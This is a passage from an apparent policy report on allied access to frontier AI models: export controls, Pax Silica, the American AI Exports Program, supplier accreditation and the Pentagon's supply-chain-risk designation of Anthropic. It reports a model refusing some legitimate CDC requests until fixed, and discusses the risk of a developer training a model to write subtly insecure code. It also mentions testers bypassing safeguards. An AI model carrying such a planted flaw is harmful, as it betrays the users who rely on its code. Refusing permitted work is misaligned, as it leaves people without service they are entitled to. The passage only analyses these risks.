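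Most cooperation between the British and Canadian institutes does not need an American official's approval. Britain's AISI can teach Canadian testers how to build a safe test environment, drawing on its own recent difficulties. The two institutes can divide up the work on open-weight models, which either can download. AISI can also run experiments that Canadian testers propose the next time a lab gives it access to a model.

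The partnership doesn't give Canada access to a model that an American lab has shared only with Britain. Findings may be harder to pass on than methods, because some will include details that a lab disclosed in confidence. The two governments plan to send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing group that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States, so the US government may see some of what Britain and Canada share, even if it has no veto over it.

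### What an ally loses by testing after release

Testers who get a model before its launch can change what the lab launches. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers bypassed an earlier version, and it credits them with finding problems before and after deployment. Ticong points out that a later review can still find faults, but too late for the lab to fix them before anyone uses the model.

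For a hosted model, this loss is partly recoverable. The developer controls the servers and can add a safeguard afterwards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, so users are exposed to the fault for only days or weeks. For an open-weight model, the loss is permanent because the developer can't recall the copies.

An ally that tests a model late also loses advance warning. If AISI learns early that a model can break into a common type of hospital software, British officials can tell hospitals to patch the software before attackers have the model. Early warning matters less if the model goes first to a few vetted American organisations, provided that none of them leaks it.

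Depth of access matters as much as timing. Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, AISI could in principle have tested it through an ordinary account, but only with the safeguards on. AISI might learn more from a week with a version without safeguards after launch than from a month with a safeguarded version before it. An ally negotiating access should ask for particular versions of a model as well as a date.

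Britain could also rely on other organisations' tests. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 would not have been enough, because it covered AI research, was based mainly on information from Anthropic, and included few tests of METR's own. CAISI's results would be more useful, and the American and British institutes have worked together since 2024. But American officials would decide which results to pass on, and they have no particular reason to test the software that runs British hospitals.

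## Country groups and export packages

A safety institute needs little beyond access to a model, but a country that wants an AI industry also needs chips, data centres and companies that can run them. The US government uses other lists and deals to decide who gets these. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports and runs the American AI Exports Program, which has the clearest published rules for how a company can become a trusted supplier. The State Department leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

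### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule placed every country in one of three groups, usually called tiers, for both chips and model weights.

Tier one was the United States and 18 close allies, whose companies could buy advanced chips for use at home with few limits. Tier three was China, Russia and other places under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, and could buy almost nothing. Every other country was in tier two and could import at most the computing power of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's limit.

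Some chip exports were exempt from the cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year needed no licence and didn't count towards it. A large cloud company from tier one could also apply for a standing approval to build data centres in tier-two countries. It then had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in tier one and put no more than 7 percent in any single tier-two country.

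The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and companies from tier-one countries could receive weights in those countries without a licence. The requirement did not cover hosted access to models.

Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in tier one. A company could therefore build a data centre of any size in Germany but faced a national cap in Poland, which was in tier two. Singapore and Israel were also in tier two, although both became founding members of Pax Silica 11 months later.

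Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It formally repealed the rule 18 months later in its chip rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

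### How countries get chips now

BIS still sorts countries into lettered groups in its export regulations. Group D:5, for example, contains the countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in D:5 or Macau, wherever the chips will be used.

The November rule added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without the licence a Brazilian competitor would need. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it might downgrade a country that tolerates evasion, or restrict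 imports from it.

Countries that need licences for a great many chips now tend to negotiate a total. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 of them are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. The buyers have to control physical and remote access to the chips and check who their customers are, and BIS will monitor whether they do. (The "SI" in the title stands for "Super Intelligence", which replaced "AI" in US government documents under Executive Order 14434.)

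The deal with Qatar has several features of the old tier two, including a ceiling, security conditions and a preference for American operators, but the number is no longer published. The Diffusion Rule set out Qatar's cap and what would raise it, whereas the figure now depends on what each government can offer. The department's announcement also mentions Qatar's promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which few countries could match.

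### Pax Silica and its members

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, the initiative covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. Its members want to depend less on vulnerable supply chains, expand production in countries they trust, and invest in one another's industries.

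The State Department described Pax Silica, its own initiative, as the first time that countries had organised around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The choice of members makes sense for supply chains, because few of the seven members have leading AI labs, but Japan and South Korea make parts of the hardware that every lab needs.

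Membership grew in stages:

- **December 2025:** the seven founders.
- **January and February 2026:** Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India.
- **June 2026:** the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined on 23 June at the opening of a summit in Washington, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The State Department counted ten new countries that week, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports.
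- **August 2026:** 25 signatories in all, by ITIF's count.

The Netherlands took part in the December launch without signing, but joined later. Its accession probably mattered more to Washington than most others, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

The AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had signed by August, is separate from the declaration but easy to confuse with it. It is about wider access to AI and its infrastructure, and is evidently the text that MLex describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A country can sign it without joining Pax Silica, so its longer list of signatories shows how many governments like the American approach to regulation, not how many are in the supply-chain group.

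The EU hesitated before joining Pax Silica. France and several other members asked how the initiative would be governed, how it related to the G7, and whether it would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and the screening of foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour and wanted a united front towards Washington, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Several member governments had also started to move ahead on their own, which put pressure on Brussels. After consulting the State Department, the Commission confirmed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force. This addressed France's concern about autonomy, but also meant that the EU could not hold the United States to the declaration's terms.

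### What membership brings

Pax Silica gives its members no right to chips or models. The declaration isn't binding, and the United States still treats members as it chooses. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) refers to better coordination "among trusted allies and partners", but the EU's access to Mythos did not change when the Commission signed.

Singapore is an even clearer case, because BIS put it on the November list of diversion risks even though it was a founding member. Officials may have had good reason, since Singapore is a major trading hub and a government can be a sincere partner while some companies on its territory resell chips to China. But this means that Washington assesses the risk country by country and shipment by shipment, even for countries that have signed the declaration. Qatar, too, had been a member for ten months before it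 got its deal for 300,000 chips.

Under its trade agreement with the United States, the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, Newswav reports. This plan wouldn't help a European buyer whose licence BIS refused.

Members can benefit by taking part in working groups, hearing early about supply-chain problems and attracting investment from one another. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The programme could help a factory that is waiting for parts, but a hospital that wants to use a restricted model has less to gain.

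### The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, the Financial Times reported that the United States and eight partners had agreed to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed the report, calling the accord a "nine-government effort". The accord, named the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, is part of Pax Silica and does not create a rival group.

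Ten countries probably signed the San Francisco Declaration. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) relays a Financial Times list of nine: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, adds Singapore in the caption to a State Department photograph of the signing. Singapore may have signed after the first report. The Press Trust of India also counted ten, in Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would join the following week. It is unclear whether they did.

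The signatories promise to identify the technologies and infrastructure AI depends on, and which of them China could interfere with. They will share information about parts of the supply chain that rely too heavily on one country or company. They also promise to better protect technologies that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage if it obtained them illegally. Helberg argued that the know-how for a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may be in three different countries, so no single government can protect them all.

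Five working groups are to coordinate this, and the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It requires more of its signatories than the original declaration does, because they must look for and fix weaknesses at home, but it still doesn't promise them supply. On 16 November, the day newspapers reported Singapore's signature, the technology press was already reporting the licence requirement for five more countries, for example in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

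### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program selects companies, unlike Pax Silica, which is a group of governments. President Trump created the program in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The "stack" is everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips to finished applications. The president wanted to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. In practice that means China, whose open-weight models are cheap and popular.

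The order told the Commerce Department to invite proposals from consortia, groups of companies that sell together. According to a Federal Register notice that October, each proposal had to offer a full stack, name target countries or regions, describe who would build, own and operate the data centres, list the federal help the consortium wanted, and comply with US export controls, investment rules and policies on end users.

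The Department of Commerce announced the American AI Exports Program's call for proposals in March 2026. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June. The conditions are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

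A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that can sell to many customers, so it doesn't need a buyer when it applies. It can have any number of members and any legal form. For each layer of the stack, the company that supplies the largest share by value must be a member. A company can cover several layers and belong to several consortia.

#### Who may lead

Each consortium needs one "anchor member", which submits the proposal and deals with the government. It must meet three conditions:

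1. It has experience of selling products or services internationally, and the capacity to manage delivery in several countries.
2. It is organised under US law and has its principal place of business in the United States. A company whose ultimate parent is foreign can't be an anchor, even if it has a large American subsidiary.
3. It is neither based in a "country of concern" nor majority-owned or controlled by such a country, its companies or its nationals.

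Congress defined "country of concern" in the 2026 defence authorisation act. China is the one that matters most here.

#### What each layer must satisfy

| Layer | Examples | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51 percent US content by value, as a presumption; a foreign company can be the largest supplier only by special exception |
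| 2. Data | Data pipelines and labelling | Members supplying it must not be based in, or majority-owned or controlled from, a country of concern |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | The model's owner must be at least 51 percent owned and controlled by US persons or entities, with no control from a country of concern; exceptions for some open-weight models and for a partner country's own company |
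| 4. Security | Cybersecurity for models and systems | Same as layer 2 |
| 5. Applications | Software for health, finance, farming, defence and so on | Same as layer 2 |

The anchor must also describe how the package protects privacy and security. No member, subcontractor or local partner at any layer may come from a country of concern. If a company from such a country still supplies something in the hardware layer, the consortium must disclose it.

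The department treats the 51 percent US-content test for hardware as a presumption, so it can accept a package that falls short or reject one that passes. "US content" means value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, and companies in Taiwan make many of the best American-designed chips. A strict test might therefore have ruled out packages built on Nvidia's products.

The test for models is stricter on Chinese ownership than the other tests. For most layers, a Chinese shareholder matters only if it holds a majority or has control. For models, the notice bars any owner that a country of concern owns or controls through "a voting or ownership interest", with no mention of a majority, so a cautious lawyer would look closely at even a small Chinese stake in a lab.

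The requirements are looser for open-weight models, whose owners need not be American if a company that passes both ownership tests deploys, adapts, secures and supports the model as part of the package. Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, are excluded no matter who deploys them.

#### National champions from partner countries

In exceptional cases, the department can let a foreign company supply the model or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for the company's home country. It calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise, a term unrelated to a reported plan to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as American "national champions". The consortium must explain why including the company serves the US national interest, and the Commerce Secretary decides after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office.

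Foreign companies do not need an exception to supply the other layers. A German software company could supply the main application in a package for Kenya, as long as an American company led the consortium.

#### How the department chooses

Every eligible proposal goes through a "national interest determination". The department considers four things:

1. compliance with the programme's requirements;
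2. potential to advance the goals of Executive Order 14320;
3. national security, including export controls, who will use the technology and for what, and cybersecurity;
4. the design of the cybersecurity layer, and whether it achieves results consistent with American standards or comparable ones.

The department has no scoring formula and can weigh each consideration differently from one proposal to the next. A consortium has a stronger case if it targets a market where buyers are choosing between American and Chinese technology and where American officials could influence the choice. The department set no limit on the number of packages and promised to designate every proposal it finds to be in the national interest. Rejected applicants get a notice and may apply again with changes, but the department does not promise to give reasons.

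#### What a designated package gets

Designation puts a package on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign buyers. The consortium then receives one or more of the following, when officials think it serves US interests:

- introductions to foreign governments and diplomatic support for particular deals;
- a place at official events;
- priority in the review of export licences linked to a deal;
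- priority referral to federal agencies that offer finance.

A consortium can ask for loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or political risk insurance, but the agencies that provide these apply their own rules. The department does not guarantee finance or a licence, and it can support a rival instead.

Faster licences became more valuable in November, when BIS began requiring chip licences for Brazil and Indonesia. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis by a Berlin think tank, had already named both countries as examples of the large, contested markets that the programme mainly targeted. A consortium in the programme that wants to equip a Brazilian company now needs a licence, but it can have its application handled faster than a competitor outside the programme. One part of the Commerce Department has thus imposed a requirement that another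 part can help selected companies to meet. This may not have been the intention, since the rule also has a clear security purpose.

Designation also doesn't protect a package from another order like that of 12 June, whatever American diplomats have told its buyers.

#### From 78 applications to 33 packages

The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Former Commerce officials told Politico that it was far fewer than expected, GPPi reports. Both accounts could be honest if the department lowered its estimate along the way. The count is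 only a weak measure of how much companies wanted to join, since one company can appear in many consortia.

The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then the scheme was called the American SI Exports Program. The department had intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so the last applicants should have heard by about 20 September. It is unclear how many of the other 45 it had refused and how many were still waiting.

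Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, leads one of the 33 export packages. The package runs on Salesforce's own cloud system, its subsidiary Informatica handles the data, and AI agents use Salesforce's xGen models or models from other companies. An anchor therefore doesn't have to be a lab or a chip maker. Salesforce does say, though, that governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology.

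A second phase opened for applications on 30 November. Companies can now form "on-demand" consortia for a single deal, and these don't have to offer the full stack.

### American chips and a European model

Suppose the French government wants a data centre with American chips to run public services, using a model from the French lab Mistral, which is GPPi's example of a possible National Champion Enterprise. An American company would have to lead the consortium, and most of the hardware, by value, should be American. Mistral could then supply the model if the Commerce Secretary agreed.

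To persuade him, the consortium would have to argue that using a French model is good for the United States. This is awkward because France probably wants to use its own model to depend less on the United States. The best argument is probably that France would otherwise buy less American hardware, or none. A French official might accept this as a fair bargain or resent having to ask.

If Belgium wants the same thing, Mistral can't be its National Champion Enterprise because Mistral isn't Belgian. The exception treats a French model in Belgium as just as foreign as a Japanese one. This is the most restrictive part of the rules for Europe, which has only a few labs of its own. Most European states have no national lab that could compete with Mistral.

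Belgium has other options. If Mistral has published the weights of a suitable model, an American company could deploy and support it as part of an ordinary package. Belgium would get its European model but depend on that company to run it, at least until it found another provider. It could also take only the hardware from a package and run Mistral's model on it, since the department expects some deals to use only some layers. Or it could ask an American company to apply for a single deal under the new on-demand phase.

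Finally, both countries could ignore the programme and buy the chips. Chip exports to France and Belgium don't need a BIS licence unless the buyer has ties to a company from an embargoed country or plans to rent such a company a lot of computing power. The two countries would give up American financing and diplomatic help, which a wealthy state may not need. The programme offers more to a country that can't pay up front, or one like Indonesia that now has to wait for licences. Such countries also have the least bargaining power if they want to keep part of the stack out of American control.

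### What critics say, and how officials answer

The programme may achieve little because American AI companies already sell abroad very well. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft and not for "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". GPPi similarly argues that companies could get public help they don't need, and officials could claim credit for sales that would have happened without them. The Belgian case supports this argument for rich countries. The argument is less convincing for poorer ones, where cheap finance could decide whether a government buys an American package or downloads a Chinese model.

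GPPi also objects to the criteria, arguing that officials have room to favour their friends because they rely on a broad idea of the national interest and don't score proposals. Officials can reasonably answer that they don't cap designations, so a favoured consortium doesn't take anyone else's place. But they also decide case by case which benefits each package receives, and diplomats' time and federal money are limited, so favouritism could move to that stage. Fogel's colleagues have already complained that the Commerce and State departments have too few staff for the work, IANS reports.

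A company that wants to sell abroad with government support can look up who is eligible, whom to contact and how long a decision should take. Would-be trusted partners have no such published guidance.

The main objection for allies is lock-in. A government that buys its chips, cloud, models and applications from one consortium will find it expensive to replace any of them, and the US government gains leverage over it. GPPi suggests that Washington could make access to restricted technology conditional on buying the rest of the stack, or offer concessions in trade talks to countries that choose American AI over Chinese or domestic products. There is no public evidence that it has done either under this programme. GPPi contrasts the programme's "buy American" message with Pax Silica's emphasis on partnership.

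Officials don't really deny that they want other countries to depend on American technology. The International Trade Administration says the programme should help ensure that "trusted American systems underpin the next generation of global digital infrastructure". Officials argue that other countries will have to depend on someone, and that the alternative to America is China. Fogel called it "a race America has to win". The argument has some force in countries that would otherwise buy from Chinese companies, but it is weaker in Europe, where some governments want to rely less on both countries.

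The published rules let buyers take part of a package, hire local partners, and in some cases use their own country's model. European companies could also gain. GPPi notes that Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens showed some enthusiasm when the department asked for comments in 2025. Whether buyers can in practice replace one layer later will depend on contracts and technical standards that the call for proposals barely mentions.

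Large companies have an advantage from the start. A small company can join a consortium, but the anchor needs international experience and the capacity to deliver in several countries, and the government doesn't refund the cost of applying. A start-up with one good product would also have had to find partners for four other layers. The on-demand phase removes that requirement, but a start-up still needs a foreign customer before it can apply. The department has reminded members that designation doesn't exempt them from competition law.

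## How governments approve or exclude AI suppliers

American diplomats can recommend an export package, but the buying government runs its own checks on the companies in it. By August 2025 Anthropic had passed the main checks in its home country, including the one for secret work. Seven months later the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

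### The checks Claude passed in the United States

A government that buys hosted access usually starts by assessing the computers the model runs on. In the United States, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Anthropic's Claude models at FedRAMP High and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the highest levels of cloud certification for unclassified information, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

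A company that does classified work needs a facility clearance, and its employees who handle secrets need personal clearances. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Such vetting also covers ownership, because a foreign shareholder with enough influence might gain access to classified information or interfere with the product.

Buyers can't judge how a model behaves from the security of its data centre, so cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model themselves, with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic has to train a replacement to fix a model, rather than patching it like ordinary software, and the replacement then goes through the tests again. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, so a government that tests slowly will usually be running an old one.

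The contract also limits what the customer may do with the model. Anthropic gave national security users separate models, called Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public's. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version in 2025, and the model refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

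### What an ally accepts and what it checks again

Allies often accept one another's judgment about companies and people, but seldom about computer systems. Under NATO's security rules, each member clears its own companies for classified contracts, and the other members rely on that clearance. The United States has similar agreements with individual allies.

Cloud accreditation doesn't automatically carry over from one country to another. Approval under FedRAMP, the US government's scheme, has no legal force in Britain or Germany, though a lab can reuse much of the evidence it collected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes principles for secure cloud services, and each department decides whether a service is good enough for its own data. In Germany, independent auditors check services against a catalogue of controls called C5. A system that will hold classified NATO information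 needs its own security approval, whatever clearance its supplier has.

France has the strictest rules on foreign control. To qualify under its SecNumCloud scheme, a provider must be beyond the reach of non-European law, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24 percent each and 39 percent together. An American lab can't qualify, however good its security. It would have to sell through a French-controlled company that runs the software on its own servers, as Thales does with Google's cloud through its subsidiary S3NS. EU governments have argued for years over whether a common European certificate should include a similar rule.

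An arrangement like this also changes who can cut off access to a model. If Claude ran on French-controlled servers with no connection back to Anthropic, neither the lab nor the Commerce Department could shut down the service in an evening, as happened in June, although they could still withhold the next version. Anthropic would have to let the model's weights leave the computers it controls or rents, which few labs will readily do with their best model.

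| Check | Does American approval count with an ally? | What the lab has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud security | Only as evidence | Satisfy each country's own scheme, or each department's in Britain |
| Company clearance | Often, under NATO rules or a security agreement | Little, if both governments confirm it |
| Staff clearances | Often, for visits and joint projects | Hire local nationals for work that a country reserves for them |
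| Data location | No | Rent or build capacity in the country, if its rules require that |
| Ownership | No; American ownership helps in Washington and is a bar under SecNumCloud | Find a local operator, or do without that market |
| Permitted use | No | Negotiate with each government |

A small lab with one good model can't spread these costs over hundreds of products, as a large cloud company can, so it will probably have to reach foreign governments through a larger company's platform.

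### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction on how it used Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision.

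Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons, and that the law on surveillance dates from before AI made so much more of it possible. A supplier is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable. But the surveillance argument is about what the law should be, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress decides that.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods, to get Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, because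 the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the department needs it.

After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that the company did not object to that use.

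### What the label barred

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out in March that this would have barred a company from defence contracting if it used Claude for its customer service chatbot. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban.

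The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. It rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from its national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) defines risk more broadly. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and extended the ban to work under defence contracts.

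Officials continued to deal with Anthropic after the designation. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them. She also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, hadn't seriously considered milder measures, and had taken its risk assessment from Michael, although its rules assigned that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

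By then the government had given up most of its technical case against Anthropic. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well switch Claude off before or during a military operation. He dropped the point a week later, because Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by training harmful behaviour into it. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose inner workings nobody can read, so its argument depended on whether officials trusted the company.

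The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit came to the opposite conclusion on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the exclusion under FASCSA by two votes to one.

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that FASCSA's wording requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, the narrower law.

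The judges did disagree on free speech. The appeals court majority in Washington held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. Lin held that the government was making an example of a critic. Lin's account fits the whole course of events better, because the refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude but not why Hegseth tried to stop a caterer with an army contract from using Claude for its menus. Lin had that order in front of her, while the appeals court was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

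Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words near it in FASCSA, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deceptive acts. It does not, in her view, cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) takes her side and calls the ruling a troubling precedent for defence contractors. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.)

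Hegseth chose what the court called "a clean break" over reviewing every contractor's uses of Claude to find the dangerous ones. The majority's best answer is that judges are poorly placed to say a wartime military should have taken the time for that review. But a clean break did not require this law. Lin noted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor under ordinary purchasing rules, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. The Pentagon replied that ordinary rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin found that they seemed to, and that Michael had never raised the problem in his memo.

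In practice, the Pentagon excludes Claude and contractors can't use it in their work for the Pentagon, but they can use it in other work, and other federal agencies can still buy it. MeriTalk described the same split in April, after the first rulings. Anthropic had told the California court that, if the full set of measures returned, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

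Neither case is over. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

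### Bans on Chinese AI services

The AI suppliers that allied governments had excluded in the year before this dispute were Chinese. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap and capable chatbot in January 2025. Within weeks, Taiwan barred its public agencies from using it, Australia ordered it off all federal government devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from its state administration that July.

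These bans mainly addressed hosted access. An official who types a draft policy into DeepSeek's app sends it to a company in China, and Chinese law can compel that company to help the state's intelligence services. The governments didn't need to show that DeepSeek had misused any data, because they could not have detected misuse or done anything about it.

Chinese open-weight models are a harder case because an American contractor can download Kimi or Qwen and run it on its own servers without sending anything back to China. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees still recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported. They were responding to the models' popularity with American companies, and warned that removing them later would take years. The Commerce Department already excludes these models from its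 export packages.

The remaining risk is that the developer trained something harmful into the model, such as a habit of writing subtly insecure code for certain users. The Pentagon feared this kind of "poisoning" from Anthropic. Tests can miss it, whoever the developer is. The fear is more reasonable with a Chinese lab, because a hostile government could secretly order the lab to do it. But anyone can study published weights for as long as they like, and the developer can't alter a downloaded copy. The risk makes it easy to defend a ban on using Chinese models in weapons systems and power grids. Stopping a contractor from sorting its invoices with Qwen requires a better argument than security, and the best one is probably that the model would be hard to remove later.

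### Technical risk, foreign control and disagreement over use

Governments have excluded AI suppliers because the product might be unsafe, because a foreign state might control the company, or because the buyer and seller disagree about how to use the product. Using one label for all three cases has some appeal, because a contractor needs to know only whether it may install a product, and a model that stops working during an operation does the same harm whatever the reason.

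The remedy depends on why a supplier was excluded. A lab can fix a security flaw and ask for another test. A company under foreign control needs new owners, or a buyer willing to run its model in isolation. If the buyer and supplier disagree about how the model may be used, the buyer can go to another supplier, and nobody else needs a warning. When one label covers all three cases, allies can't tell which one applies.

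No allied government is publicly known to have copied the designation of Anthropic, although a defence ministry could have avoided Claude without announcing it. The public evidence suggests that allies didn't believe Anthropic was a saboteur. In July the European Commission still hoped to join Project Glasswing, and in November France and Canada signed the Paris declaration alongside the company. An ally might have found Anthropic's two restrictions reassuring, though the one on surveillance protects only Americans.

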